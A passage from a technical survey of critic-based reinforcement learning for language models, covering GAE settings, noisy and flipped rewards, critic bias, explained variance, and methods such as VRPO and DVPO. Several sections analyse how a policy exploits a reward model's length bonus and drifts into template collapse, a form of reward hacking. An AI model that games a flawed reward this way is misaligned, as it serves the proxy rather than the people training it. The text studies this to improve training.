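| 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 → +0.50 | −0.45 → +0.41 | −0.13 → 0.00 |
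| 2 | 0.6 | −0.60 → +0.40 | −0.58 → +0.32 | −0.45 → −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.20 → +0.80 | −0.19 → +0.76 | −0.10 → +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.20 → +0.80 | −0.20 → +0.80 | −0.20 → +0.80 |

A λ of 0.5 is far below the usual setting, but it produces about the same decay from one of these four positions to the next as λ = 0.95 produces over 14 tokens of a longer response.

At λ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the false reward makes the second token's advantage positive, so training reinforces the token that the critic identified as the mistake. At λ = 0.5, the advantage stays negative because the critic's estimate of the damage is larger than what remains of the false reward. The last token's advantage is +0.80 in every column. The critic's accuracy does not prevent this, because its prediction was correctly low and the false reward is far above it.

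### What the critic learns from flipped rewards

The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and a target. If λ is 1 in the targets, the target at every token is the observed final reward. The best prediction at a point s is then the average observed reward of responses that continue from s. Let p(s) be the true chance of success from there. If flips depend only on whether the response is correct, that average is

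ρ⁺ + J p(s)

where J is Youden's index. The constant ρ⁺ cancels when training subtracts the baseline, just as it does within a group. But the difference in value between two points in a response, which tells training which tokens helped, shrinks by the factor J.

With 20% of marks flipped in each direction, J is 0.6. The values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 in the example become 0.50, 0.56 and 0.32, so the drop caused by the second token shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24. The targets are still zeros and ones, but they vary slightly more than before. The critic therefore needs about 3.2 times as many responses to estimate the drop with the same relative precision.

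The scatter also affects the critic's updates. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show that the expected squared gradient at the critic's output layer is proportional to

(V(s) − E[R | s])² + Var(R | s)

where R is the observed reward. Noise does not move the best prediction, but as the critic improves, the first term shrinks and the second remains, so noise comes to dominate the updates. (*DVPO* (2025), a method designed for noisy rewards, starts from the same problem.) Flips create variance even where there was none. If the policy never solves a prompt, its correct rewards are all 0 and have no variance, but with 20% flips the variance is 0.16.

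Zhou and colleagues measured these gradients in a nine-billion-parameter model trained on open-ended programming problems. Prompts with more variable rewards produced larger critic gradients, and the pattern was stronger at later checkpoints. To correct for this, they divided each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards and updated the critic four times per batch. Two of three runs without these changes collapsed, compared with none of three runs with them. The rewards varied because the policy performed unevenly, not because the rewards were wrong, but the division scales the loss the same way in either case.

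Removing doubtful rewards from the critic's data can backfire. Responses that hit the length limit have noisy rewards because the score applies to unfinished work. Zhou and colleagues left these responses out of both the policy's and the critic's updates. The critic then learns the average reward of finished responses only. They prove that with an accurate critic of this kind, the policy maximises its reward *given that it finishes*, so a policy that finishes one response in ten and gets all of those right would get a perfect score on this objective. In their run, the share of unfinished responses approached 100%. Leaving unfinished responses out of only the policy's updates worked better.

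A critic also dampens individual reward errors, since one flipped reward barely changes a prediction learned from thousands of responses. *VIMPO* (2026) uses rewards only in the value targets and derives the policy's advantages from the policy's own probabilities. With 25% of rewards flipped, it scored higher than GRPO on every benchmark tested, although the noise hurt both methods. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the test does not isolate the effect of using rewards only in the value targets.

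### Rescaling over the batch

Many PPO implementations divide advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch. Suppose a policy solves each prompt 98% of the time, the verifier flips 10% of marks, and the critic predicts each prompt's average observed reward. At λ = 1, the advantages then have a standard deviation of 0.32, and flips account for 88% of their variance. Dividing by 0.32 roughly triples both the noise and the small remaining signal. REINFORCE++ would have a similar effect in a batch of near-tied groups.

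*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) leaves this division out of its recipe for stable training with a critic. The recipe also keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards and trains the critic to predict final rewards. With one response per prompt, it matched or beat a group-based method on mathematics in models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

### Errors that the critic can predict

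Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 to the score for every token in a response, regardless of quality. The critic then learns

p(s) + 0.001 × expected length of the response from s

and treats the bonus as real value. A word such as "Alternatively" that typically leads to 200 more tokens raises the prediction by 0.2, even if it does nothing for the chance of a correct answer. GRPO would spread the credit for a long response evenly over its tokens. An accurate critic gives more of it to the words that made the response long, so a better critic could help the policy exploit the bonus faster. More data will not correct the critic, because its prediction of the observed reward is already right.

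This kind of failure can also happen without a critic. In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained dialogue models on a noisy reward model, and responses grew much longer under PPO and also under GRPO, which has no critic.

### Critics that start out wrong

A critic can be inaccurate even when every reward is correct. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a rule-based answer checker. Under PPO's usual settings, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

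Yuan and colleagues trace a bias in the advantage estimates to starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as the response proceeds, and each increase is a positive one-step error. If predictions rise by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95, these errors alone add up to an advantage of about +0.2 for a token far from the end, and less for a token near it. Early tokens thus get a bonus whatever their content. They argue that this bias led the model to write shorter responses. The shortening stopped when they trained the critic before RL on responses from the frozen starting policy, a step they call value pretraining.

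The second fault Yuan and colleagues identify concerns the critic's targets. With λ = 0.95, the final reward makes up only 0.6% of the target 100 tokens before the end, and the critic's own predictions supply the rest. A reward, correct or not, therefore affects the value estimates at early tokens only over many updates. To fix this, they use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and keep a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They combine this change with value pretraining and call the method VC-PPO.

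| Method | λ for critic's targets | λ for policy's advantages | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, usual settings | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | none | none | 35.8% |

Pretraining the critic for 100 steps gave better results than pretraining it for 50 or 150. The evidence for the second fault is less clear, because the paper's run "without" separate values of λ has the same AIME scores as the run with both at 1, and they may be the same run. If so, the paper never tests a pretrained critic with targets at λ = 0.95.

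When λ is set to 1 in the critic's targets, a single flipped reward becomes the wrong target at every token of the response. Yuan and colleagues argue that critics tolerate variance better than policies do, but their rewards came from a reliable checker.

### When a wrong baseline biases the update

A common defence of imperfect critics is that a wrong baseline adds variance but no bias. To see when this holds, write out GAE with γ = 1 and group the terms:

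Aₜ = λ^(T−t) R + (1 − λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λ^(T−t−1)V(s_T)] − V(sₜ)

The last term, V(sₜ), depends only on the prompt and the tokens before token t, so it averages out like any other baseline. At λ = 1 the bracket has no weight, so V(sₜ) is the only prediction left and the defence holds. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) uses λ = 1 in its main experiments for this reason.

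When λ is below 1, the critic's later predictions also count toward the advantage, and they depend on which token the policy chose at t. For a token 100 places from the end at λ = 0.95, the later predictions have 99.4% of the weight and the actual reward 0.6%. If the critic overrates every response that contains the word "Certainly" by 0.2, then at λ = 0.95 choosing that word early in a long response inflates its estimated advantage by almost 0.2, and more samples do not remove the error. At λ = 1, the word gets no such bonus on average.

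Yuan and colleagues write that an arbitrary value function adds no bias at any λ, but their derivation removes only V(sₜ) and leaves the later value predictions in place. The claim also contradicts the original analysis by Schulman and colleagues.

Even at λ = 1, the policy-gradient estimate is unbiased only for the observed reward. If the reward model favours long answers, the average update still follows the gradient of that flawed reward.

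The defence also fails if the critic trains on a batch before predicting baselines for that batch, because the critic could then learn part of each reward, and the baseline would subtract that part. *T1* (2026), a system for training agents that work in a computer terminal, updates its critic first at each step but gives the policy the predictions from before the update.

A little bias can still be worthwhile. In a test on reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. At the maximum response length of 8,192 tokens, λ = 0.999888 leaves the first token with 40% of the final reward, whereas λ = 0.95 would leave it with almost none. Yuan and colleagues also got the best results with λ slightly below 1. Both results come from tasks with checkable answers. Noisy rewards increase the variance at λ = 1 but also make the critic less accurate,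 so the best λ could be higher or lower.

### Critics that cannot judge a partial response

Critics often assign credit to individual tokens poorly. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic's predictions with the success rates of continuations sampled from the same points. The success rates often jumped from one reasoning step to the next, while the predictions barely moved. Over training, the critic got better at telling good responses from bad ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

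They attribute this "value flattening" partly to giving every token the same target. If v₁, …, v_T are the predictions in a response and v̄ is their mean, the average loss splits into two parts:

mean of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the vₜ

The second part penalises any variation within the response. In the four-token example with a reward of 0, the predictions 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.173, while a flat 0.375 has a loss of 0.141. With unlimited responses, the true values would still have the lowest average loss, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. It can matter when data are limited, and flips shrink the true jumps, which makes them harder to learn. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated points per response, its error fell by 36% at the point 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

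In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) suspect a more basic limit. A standard critic reads a partial response and outputs a number in one pass through the network. Predicting whether a partial solution will succeed may require working through the rest of it, and results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential computation than one pass can provide. A larger network would still have this limit.

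To test this, Shan and colleagues froze an eight-billion-parameter policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten random seeds per size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results at each size varied sharply between seeds. The researchers then built a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its error was lower than that of the earlier critics at every size and fell as size increased. The table shows how often each critic picked the best of several possible next steps.

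| Next steps to choose from | Chance | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The standard critic is only slightly better than chance, so it is a poor basis for deciding which step deserves credit. In full training runs, the policy with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Each training step used about 2.1 times the resources of a PPO step. The generative critic might also withstand random flips better, but Shan and colleagues did not test that. It still learns by matching observed rewards, so it would also learn a length bonus.

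### Explained variance as a health check

Developers commonly judge a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

An EV of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant. In one *T1* configuration, EV was −39, so the critic's errors had 40 times the variance of the rewards. Doubling the critic's learning rate relative to the policy's raised EV to +0.11.

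Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, break the measure down as

EV = (S − C) / (S + N)

where S is the variance of the true expected reward across states, C is the variance of the critic's errors, and N is the variance of rewards around their expected value. EV is zero when the critic's errors are as large as the differences it is supposed to capture. Below that point, using the critic makes advantages noisier than using an average reward. Their method, EVPO, switches to the average whenever EV is zero or negative. It beat both PPO and GRPO on four tasks, including a box-pushing puzzle where it succeeded 60% of the time, against 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO.

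Flipped rewards lower the highest explained variance (EV) a critic can reach. Suppose a policy solves half its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts these rates exactly has an EV of 0.64. If the verifier flips 20% of its marks at random, even a critic that exactly predicts the expected observed reward for each prompt has an EV of only 0.23. A low EV may therefore reflect a noisy verifier rather than a poor critic.

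A high EV can also mislead. The formula from Pan and colleagues assumes that the critic's errors are independent of the noise in the rewards. A critic that has memorised flipped marks violates this assumption, and its EV rises because it reproduces the noise. This can happen if the code measures EV on responses that the critic has already trained on, or if a faulty checker makes the same mistake each time a prompt comes up. Measuring EV against targets computed with λ below 1 can also inflate it, because those targets contain the critic's own predictions.

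EV can improve as the policy fails. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparison runs, EV approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed. In another, it stayed positive while the policy's performance declined.

It helps to measure EV on fresh responses, as *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use search tools, did every 50 steps. Crediting segments of a response separately worked better than standard PPO only once EV exceeded about 0.60, which took roughly 100 steps for a seven-billion-parameter model and 150 for a three-billion one. The threshold is well above zero because the credit for a segment is the difference between two predictions and contains the errors of both.

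Testing the critic on fresh responses reveals whether it has memorised random flips in the rewards, but not whether it has learned a length bonus, because the rewards for fresh responses include the bonus too. If the bonus accounts for half the variance of the observed rewards and is independent of quality, a critic that predicts only the bonus has an explained variance (EV) of 0.5. Detecting this error requires comparing the critic's predictions with true rewards, which for helpfulness means asking people for new judgments.

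## Value models trained to resist noisy rewards

An ordinary critic fits whatever rewards it receives, including their errors. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues published VRPO (Value Model Boosting for Robust Policy Optimization), which restricts what the critic can learn in the hope that it will learn the signal without the errors. VRPO changes only the critic and keeps the standard PPO policy update.

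### Where the advantages land

Zhu and colleagues argue that reward noise passes through GAE and makes a model fail to pick out the key words in a response when it estimates advantages. They plotted the advantage of every token in a right and a wrong answer to a physics problem about a splitting nucleus. Under PPO, advantages in the right answer rose towards the end, and in the wrong answer irrelevant words got high advantages as well as relevant ones. With VRPO, phrases such as "initial mass M" stood out, and the wrong answer got lower advantages than the right one. They connect the rise under PPO with responses that keep getting longer, since late tokens earn the most credit. They call the failure a collapse in advantage estimation, although the advantages are misplaced rather than zero.

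This token-level evidence consists of visualised examples. The paper also includes one small numerical test, in which GPT-4o identified the keywords in 30 to 50 answers from each of seven datasets. On average, 26.8% of the keywords were among the 20 tokens with the highest advantages under VRPO, compared with 24.0% under PPO. VRPO did better on five datasets and worse on two. Both methods were trained on noisy rewards, so the test cannot show that noise caused high advantages to be misplaced.

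The rising advantages in right answers may have a simpler cause. Suppose that a critic predicts the same value v at every token and the final reward is R. With γ = 1, every one-step error except the last is zero, so

Aₜ = λ^(T−t) × (R − v)

For a right answer, this is positive and grows towards the end of the response whenever λ is below 1, even if every reward is correct. A critic that barely distinguishes between parts of a response is enough to produce this pattern, and the previous section described how common such critics are.

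### How VRPO restricts the critic

The first restriction is an information bottleneck, a narrow channel between the text and the value estimate. Let X be the prompt and the response so far, Z a compressed representation of it, and Y the return that the critic has to predict. VRPO aims to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours representations that predict the return. The second charges for everything that Z retains about the text, at a price set by β.

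Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so VRPO optimises an approximation. At each token, an encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of Z. The code draws a random value z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and a small network predicts the return from z. The loss is

(prediction − target)² + β × KL(distribution of z ‖ standard normal)

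For a single coordinate, the KL term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case z is noise that carries no information about the text. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 carries a precise signal and has a KL term of 3.8, which is then multiplied by β. Encoding a detail therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the KL penalty it adds. A feature that helps with thousands of responses can do this, but a quirk of one response that lets the critic memorise one flipped mark probably won't.

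The second restriction ties the critic to language. A critic usually starts as a language model whose output layer, which turns hidden states into next-token probabilities, gives way to a layer that outputs a value. VRPO attaches a frozen language output layer as well and adds two losses:

L_ent = Σ H[P(yₜ)]

L_ppl = Σ −log P(yₜ = actual token)

H is entropy, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread over many tokens. The first loss pushes the critic's language predictions to be confident. The second pushes them to be correct, since the first alone would reward confident mistakes. Each sum covers only the tokens where its own quantity exceeds a threshold, which the main experiments set to include about 80% of tokens. Both losses have a weight of 0.5.

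Because the language layer is frozen, training can reduce these losses only by changing the hidden states beneath it. Those states must stay usable for predicting text, and Zhu and colleagues expect this to keep them sensitive to the meaning of words when the rewards are misleading. Neither loss contains any information about which response is better.

### Dialogue with a learned reward model

The experiment closest to RLHF trained a telephone assistant that answers calls on a user's behalf. The reward model and the policy both started from Qwen3-8B, and the reward model learned from 36,000 labelled samples of real-world dialogue. GPT-4o held conversations with the trained policy and scored them against a fixed rubric for task completion, handling of the request's details, and fluency. The table gives the average of the three scores.

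| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO with a modified reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 150 | 39.1% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 85.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 48.1% | 49.8% | 83.8% |
| End | 36.2% | 40.1% | 47.7% | 83.8% |

The difference at the end is too large for chance or a lenient judge to explain. But VRPO did not produce a better assistant than PPO, since both peaked at about 88%, and VRPO finished two points below the untrained policy. A developer who evaluated PPO every 50 steps and kept the best version would have had an equally good model. VRPO's benefit is that missing the right moment to stop does much less harm, which matters when developers have no trustworthy evaluation for deciding when to stop.

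The fourth column shows the result when the researchers applied their method to the reward model but not the critic. This delayed the decline only slightly. They conclude that the correction is better applied to the critic, because the critic gives a signal at every token.

Average response length stayed at 94 to 95 under VRPO, while it grew under PPO and GRPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to this growth. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so credit piling up on late tokens cannot explain why its responses grew. A reward model that scores long answers higher could explain the growth under both methods. GRPO also divides by response length, which reduces the penalty on long wrong answers and may have contributed to its growth.

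On 1,110 samples, four annotators gave an average fluency score of 4.53 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave 4.51. GPT-4o's scores are therefore unlikely to be much too high or too low overall, though it and the annotators may still have disagreed about individual conversations.

### Majority votes as labels

The other experiments used questions with known answers but withheld the answer key from training. The starting model answered each of 39,000 maths problems five times, and its most common answer became the label if that answer appeared at least three times. For Qwen3-8B, 31,209 problems passed this filter. According to the paper, a significant portion of the resulting rewards were inaccurate, and the training data for Llama-3.1-8B was only 42.33% accurate.

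The most striking results come from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last two columns below show averages over seven benchmarks (four in mathematics and three in science and factual knowledge), with and without AIME24, a 30-question competition.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Average | Average without AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 6.67% | 22.37% | 24.99% |
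| GRPO | 50.4% | 6.67% | 14.41% | 15.70% |
| REINFORCE++ | 63.8% | 6.67% | 18.59% | 20.57% |
| PPO | 67.4% | 13.33% | 20.60% | 21.81% |
| Dr. GRPO | 73.0% | 13.33% | 23.65% | 25.37% |
| λ-GRPO | 74.0% | 10.00% | 24.08% | 26.43% |
| VRPO | 72.2% | 23.33% | 25.08% | 25.38% |

GRPO's collapse probably came from dividing by the group's standard deviation, by response length, or both. Dr. GRPO differs from GRPO in dropping these two divisions, and it did not collapse in the results Zhu and colleagues tabulated. They first attributed GRPO's collapse to its lack of a value model, but Dr. GRPO has no value model either.

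Dividing by response length seems the more likely cause of the collapse. When rewards are 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of mixed groups only modestly, whereas response lengths can differ far more. λ-GRPO, which changes how GRPO weights responses of different lengths, also avoided the collapse. No run removed just one of the divisions, so this is a guess.

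VRPO leads the table because of its AIME24 score, which is ten points higher than Dr. GRPO's. That difference is three questions, or roughly one standard error if the model attempted each question once. Without AIME24, VRPO and Dr. GRPO tie, and λ-GRPO is a point ahead of both.

For the stronger Qwen3-8B model, no method collapsed, and average scores ranged from 34.55% for PPO to 38.14% for VRPO, with REINFORCE++ and Dr. GRPO both at about 36.6%. VRPO still leads those two by about 1.5 points when AIME24 is excluded. VRPO's AIME24 score is puzzling because it rose from 33.33% in an earlier version of the paper to 46.67% in the published table, while the other three mathematics scores stayed the same. The published text still gives the old mathematics average of 60.55%, but the scores in the table average 63.88%. With the old AIME24 score, VRPO's overall average would be 36.2%, slightly below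 REINFORCE++ and Dr. GRPO. Four runs of VRPO with different random seeds gave mathematics averages within half a point of one another, which is reassuring about VRPO but doesn't show how much the competing methods vary.

On Llama, where most labels were wrong, every method tested scored lower in mathematics than the untrained model. VRPO averaged 24.9%, GRPO 23.9% and PPO 22.8%. VRPO's restricted critic reduced the damage slightly but could not recover answers missing from the labels.

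Majority-vote labels do not always make GRPO collapse. In a separate experiment, the Qwen2.5 model was trained on the benchmark questions themselves, with each label decided by majority vote among 32 attempts. Its average score rose from 22.3% to 24.4% with GRPO, 23.8% with PPO and 25.8% with VRPO.

### Which parts of VRPO matter

That separate experiment is also where the researchers took VRPO apart. The averages below cover the four mathematics benchmarks.

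| Critic | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 39.5% |
| Bottleneck only | 38.5% |
| Language losses only | 39.3% |
| Both, with a two-layer bottleneck | 42.8% |
| Both, with a one-layer bottleneck (VRPO) | 42.4% |

Zhu and colleagues say that each part helps on its own and that the two reinforce each other. Each part alone beats the untrained model, but so does ordinary PPO, and only the two together beat PPO. That could be a real interaction, but it could also be luck, because AIME24 and AMC23, with 70 questions between them, account for almost 90% of the 2.9-point gain over PPO. On MATH-500 the gain is 0.8 points.

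The best evidence that the critic matters is that applying the language losses to the policy instead lowered the average to 37.9%, 4.5 points below VRPO and also below PPO. Training the critic on ordinary next-token prediction, without the entropy loss or the selection of uncertain tokens, gave 39.5%, no better than PPO.

The average also depends on the share of tokens that count towards the language losses. It was 38.6% with 20% of tokens, 40.5% with 50%, 42.4% with 80% and 41.2% with all of them. When a separate language model measured the uncertainty, 80% was again the best of three settings, with an average of 41.4%. The researchers chose 80% using the same benchmarks on which they report VRPO's results, so the 42.4% is probably somewhat too high.

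These results do not measure whether VRPO's critic predicts the true chance of success better than PPO's does. The critic's explained variance rose steadily during training, but it was calculated against targets that contained the noisy rewards and the critic's own predictions. Shan and colleagues make the related complaint that studies of VRPO and several similar methods do not isolate the critic's accuracy as a cause of better performance.

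### Whether a critic can correct a wrong reward

A critic in RLHF learns from the reward model's scores, so it is hard to see how it could be more accurate than the reward model. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* argues that no new evidence about people's preferences arrives after they finish comparing responses, so a value model derived from a reward model contains no information that wasn't already in the comparisons. The paper proposes training a value model directly on the comparisons.

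VRPO's bottleneck has the same problem, because its objective rewards keeping whatever predicts the *observed* return. The bottleneck should discard random errors, which no feature of the text predicts. But if the reward model consistently favours long answers, length predicts the return, so the objective encourages the bottleneck to keep information about length.

A second difficulty is that at λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so it cannot change the average update. Shan and colleagues consider this a strength of value models compared with step-by-step reward models, because an imperfect critic does no lasting harm. But for the same reason, even a perfect critic cannot remove a reward model's bias towards length.

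Yet VRPO held response length steady in the dialogue experiment. One possible explanation is that λ was below 1, so the critic's later predictions largely determined the advantages of early tokens. If the restricted critic did not learn the length bonus, early tokens that lead to longer responses would get almost no extra credit. VRPO would then be replacing the reward model's bias with the critic's predictions, and the bias introduced by setting λ below 1, normally a drawback, would help keep length steady.

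Alternatively, VRPO's policy may have changed more slowly than PPO's and not yet reached the point where PPO failed. VRPO's score was already slipping after step 100. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the starting policy would help distinguish between these explanations, as would repeating the dialogue runs at λ = 1.

### Predicting a distribution of returns

*DVPO*, a companion paper from the same group, replaces the ordinary critic's single output, the expected return, with 200 quantiles that together describe how the return is likely to be distributed. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. Three output heads each predict all 200 quantiles, and the method averages their predictions.

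The critic learns each quantile with an asymmetric loss. For the 90% quantile, predicting too low is penalised nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when a tenth of returns lie above the prediction. Another loss penalises the lowest tenth of the quantiles for being more spread out than their targets, which is meant to make the critic ignore misleadingly bad outcomes. A third penalises the highest tenth for being less spread out than their targets and is meant to preserve promising outcomes. Other terms match the averages of these two tails to their targets, discourage underestimating the mean, and keep the three heads in agreement.

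DVPO computes advantages by applying GAE to each of the 200 quantiles and averaging the results. Since GAE only adds and subtracts values with fixed weights, this average equals the ordinary GAE advantage computed from the mean of the quantiles. The policy update therefore uses only the mean, and the distribution's shape can help only indirectly, by changing which mean the critic learns.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the mean return determines the whole distribution, so the critic has little else to learn. For example, if responses from some point succeed 30% of the time, the return is 1 with probability 30% and 0 with probability 70%. A reward model's continuous scores leave more to learn beyond the mean. But the observed reward is a single number, so all the spread in the quantile targets comes from the critic's own predictions at later points in the response.

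Treating the tails differently also assumes that harmful noise is mostly in the lower tail. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, the return is unexpectedly high, and DVPO is designed to preserve such outcomes.

### Worst-case values

*DVPO* aims to correct the pessimism of an older approach to uncertainty, the robust Bellman equation. In reinforcement learning, the standard Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the expected immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The robust version replaces the expectation with the worst case over a set of plausible environments, so the resulting policy should perform tolerably even if the environment is worse than it seems. *DVPO* argues that a value model trained this way collapses towards its lowest estimates, discards evidence of good outcomes and makes the policy too cautious to do well on unfamiliar tasks.

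To test this with a simplified stand-in, the researchers built a version of PPO whose critic has several heads and uses the lowest prediction as both its estimate and its training target. The heads differ because of chance in training, so taking the minimum guards against disagreement between their predictions, which may have little to do with errors in the reward.

Lowering every prediction by the same amount c would hardly affect the policy. With γ = 1, it would change the GAE advantage by c × λ^(T−t), which is close to zero for early tokens when λ is 0.95. Taking the minimum across heads matters because it lowers some predictions more than others. Text on which the heads disagree gets an extra penalty, and the policy learns to avoid it. This could protect against a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses, but it would also discourage good but unusual ones.

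The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first two numeric columns give averages over the same seven benchmarks as before, after training on majority-vote labels for mathematics or science. The last column gives the average over five kinds of telephone dialogue, after training with a learned reward model on only one of them.

| Method | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
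| Before training | 34.6% | 34.6% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 35.3% | 35.8% | 28.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 36.8% | 36.3% | 56.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | 36.7% | 37.7% | 83.9% |
| PPO | 34.7% | 37.3% | 85.2% |
| PPO with worst-case values | 36.0% | 36.2% | none |
| DVPO | 39.7% | 39.6% | 86.8% |

The results give mixed support to the criticism of worst-case values. The worst-case method beat ordinary PPO on the subject it was trained on, whether science or mathematics. After training on science, it did worse than PPO in mathematics (60.7% against 63.3%), which fits the criticism, but after training on mathematics it did marginally better in science. It has no dialogue score because the model stopped following the required response format, which is the clearest sign of poor generalisation in the paper. Small differences between the science scores mean little, because all of them are between 2% and 6% and may have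 been affected by strict scoring or badly formatted answers. One of the three science benchmarks, GPQA, is normally a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

DVPO has the highest average in every column. In mathematics, it leads Dr. GRPO by 3.0 points, or by 1.5 without AIME24. It also beats VRPO's 38.1% on what appears to be the same test, but nearly all of that gap comes from AIME24, where the difference is again ten points.

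In dialogue, DVPO gained only half a point over the untrained model. The researchers stopped these runs after a limited number of steps because some methods got much worse with more training. In VRPO's dialogue experiment, PPO also seemed to be training well at first but later collapsed, so we can't tell from the dialogue results whether DVPO would collapse in a longer run.

Dr. GRPO prevented collapse on majority-vote labels by removing GRPO's divisions, but the same column shows that it lost 30 points with a learned reward model. REINFORCE++ did much better, although it has no value model either. This may be partly because its batch-wide scaling keeps the size of the updates independent of the reward model's scale.

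DVPO's gains also depend on careful tuning. After training on science, predicting quantiles with the basic loss alone gave an average of 36.6%, less than PPO's 37.3%. Encouraging the heads to agree raised this to 38.0%, and adding the tail and mean losses raised it to 39.6%. The main experiments used a risk interval of 0.1. The average fell to 37.0% at 0.05 and to 37.4% at 0.2, so changing this setting in either direction removed essentially all of DVPO's advantage over PPO. A developer with noisy rewards and no correct answers to check against would have no obvious way to find the right value.

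## How weak reward signals lead a model to ignore its input

A policy can keep producing varied, fluent reasoning that no longer depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. They studied it in language models trained as agents, mostly on small tasks such as pushing boxes in the grid puzzle Sokoban or crossing a slippery frozen lake. A collapsed agent might respond to every Sokoban board with some version of "I should move towards the box and push it to the target", worded differently each time. VRPO was meant to address a different problem, the loss of key words within a response.

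Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak reward signals. When all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, the reward contributes little to the update, and other terms in the loss dominate. They have stronger evidence that the collapse happens than that weak reward signals cause it.

### Why entropy misses the failure

Developers often monitor entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are. Let X be the prompt, including everything the agent has seen so far, and Z the reasoning it writes. Then

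H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the diversity of reasoning across all prompts, and H(Z | X) is the variation between samples for the same prompt. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much can be inferred from the reasoning about which prompt it came from.

Suppose there are eight equally likely prompts, and the policy has four equally likely lines of reasoning for each, none of which it uses for any other prompt. Then H(Z | X) is 2 bits, I(X; Z) is 3 bits, and H(Z) is 5 bits. If the policy instead chooses equally among the same four stock lines for every prompt, H(Z | X) is still 2 bits, but I(X; Z) is zero. With 32 stock lines, H(Z | X) rises to 5 bits and I(X; Z) stays at zero. Training code usually logs an estimate of H(Z | X), so the developer would see no change with four stock lines and an apparent improvement with 32.

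| | Depends on the prompt | Does not depend on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between samples | Healthy, diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Hardly varies between samples | Relevant but rigid reasoning | Complete collapse |

### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Nobody can compute I(X; Z) exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They take P prompts with several reasoning traces each and calculate how likely the policy is to write each trace under each of the P prompts. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, a trace should usually be most likely under its own prompt. Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces that are. After a complete template collapse, each trace is equally likely under every prompt, and accuracy falls to the chance level of 1/P, which is 1.6% for 64 prompts and 12.5% for eight.

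A finer measure uses the size of the difference. Let Lⱼ be the log-probability of a trace under prompt j. For a trace from prompt i, the estimate is

Lᵢ − log[(1/P) Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)]

averaged over all traces. It is zero if a trace is equally likely under every prompt. With eight prompts, a trace 100 times as likely under its own prompt as under each of the others scores 2.01. The maximum is ln 8, or 2.08, so the measure says little about differences between traces that are already easy to match.

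Both measures can miss a failure to use the prompt. An agent that copies the board into its reasoning and then ignores it would get a perfect score. From the second turn on, X also includes the agent's earlier reasoning, so a trace can match its own history just by repeating it. First-turn versions of the measures avoid this second problem.

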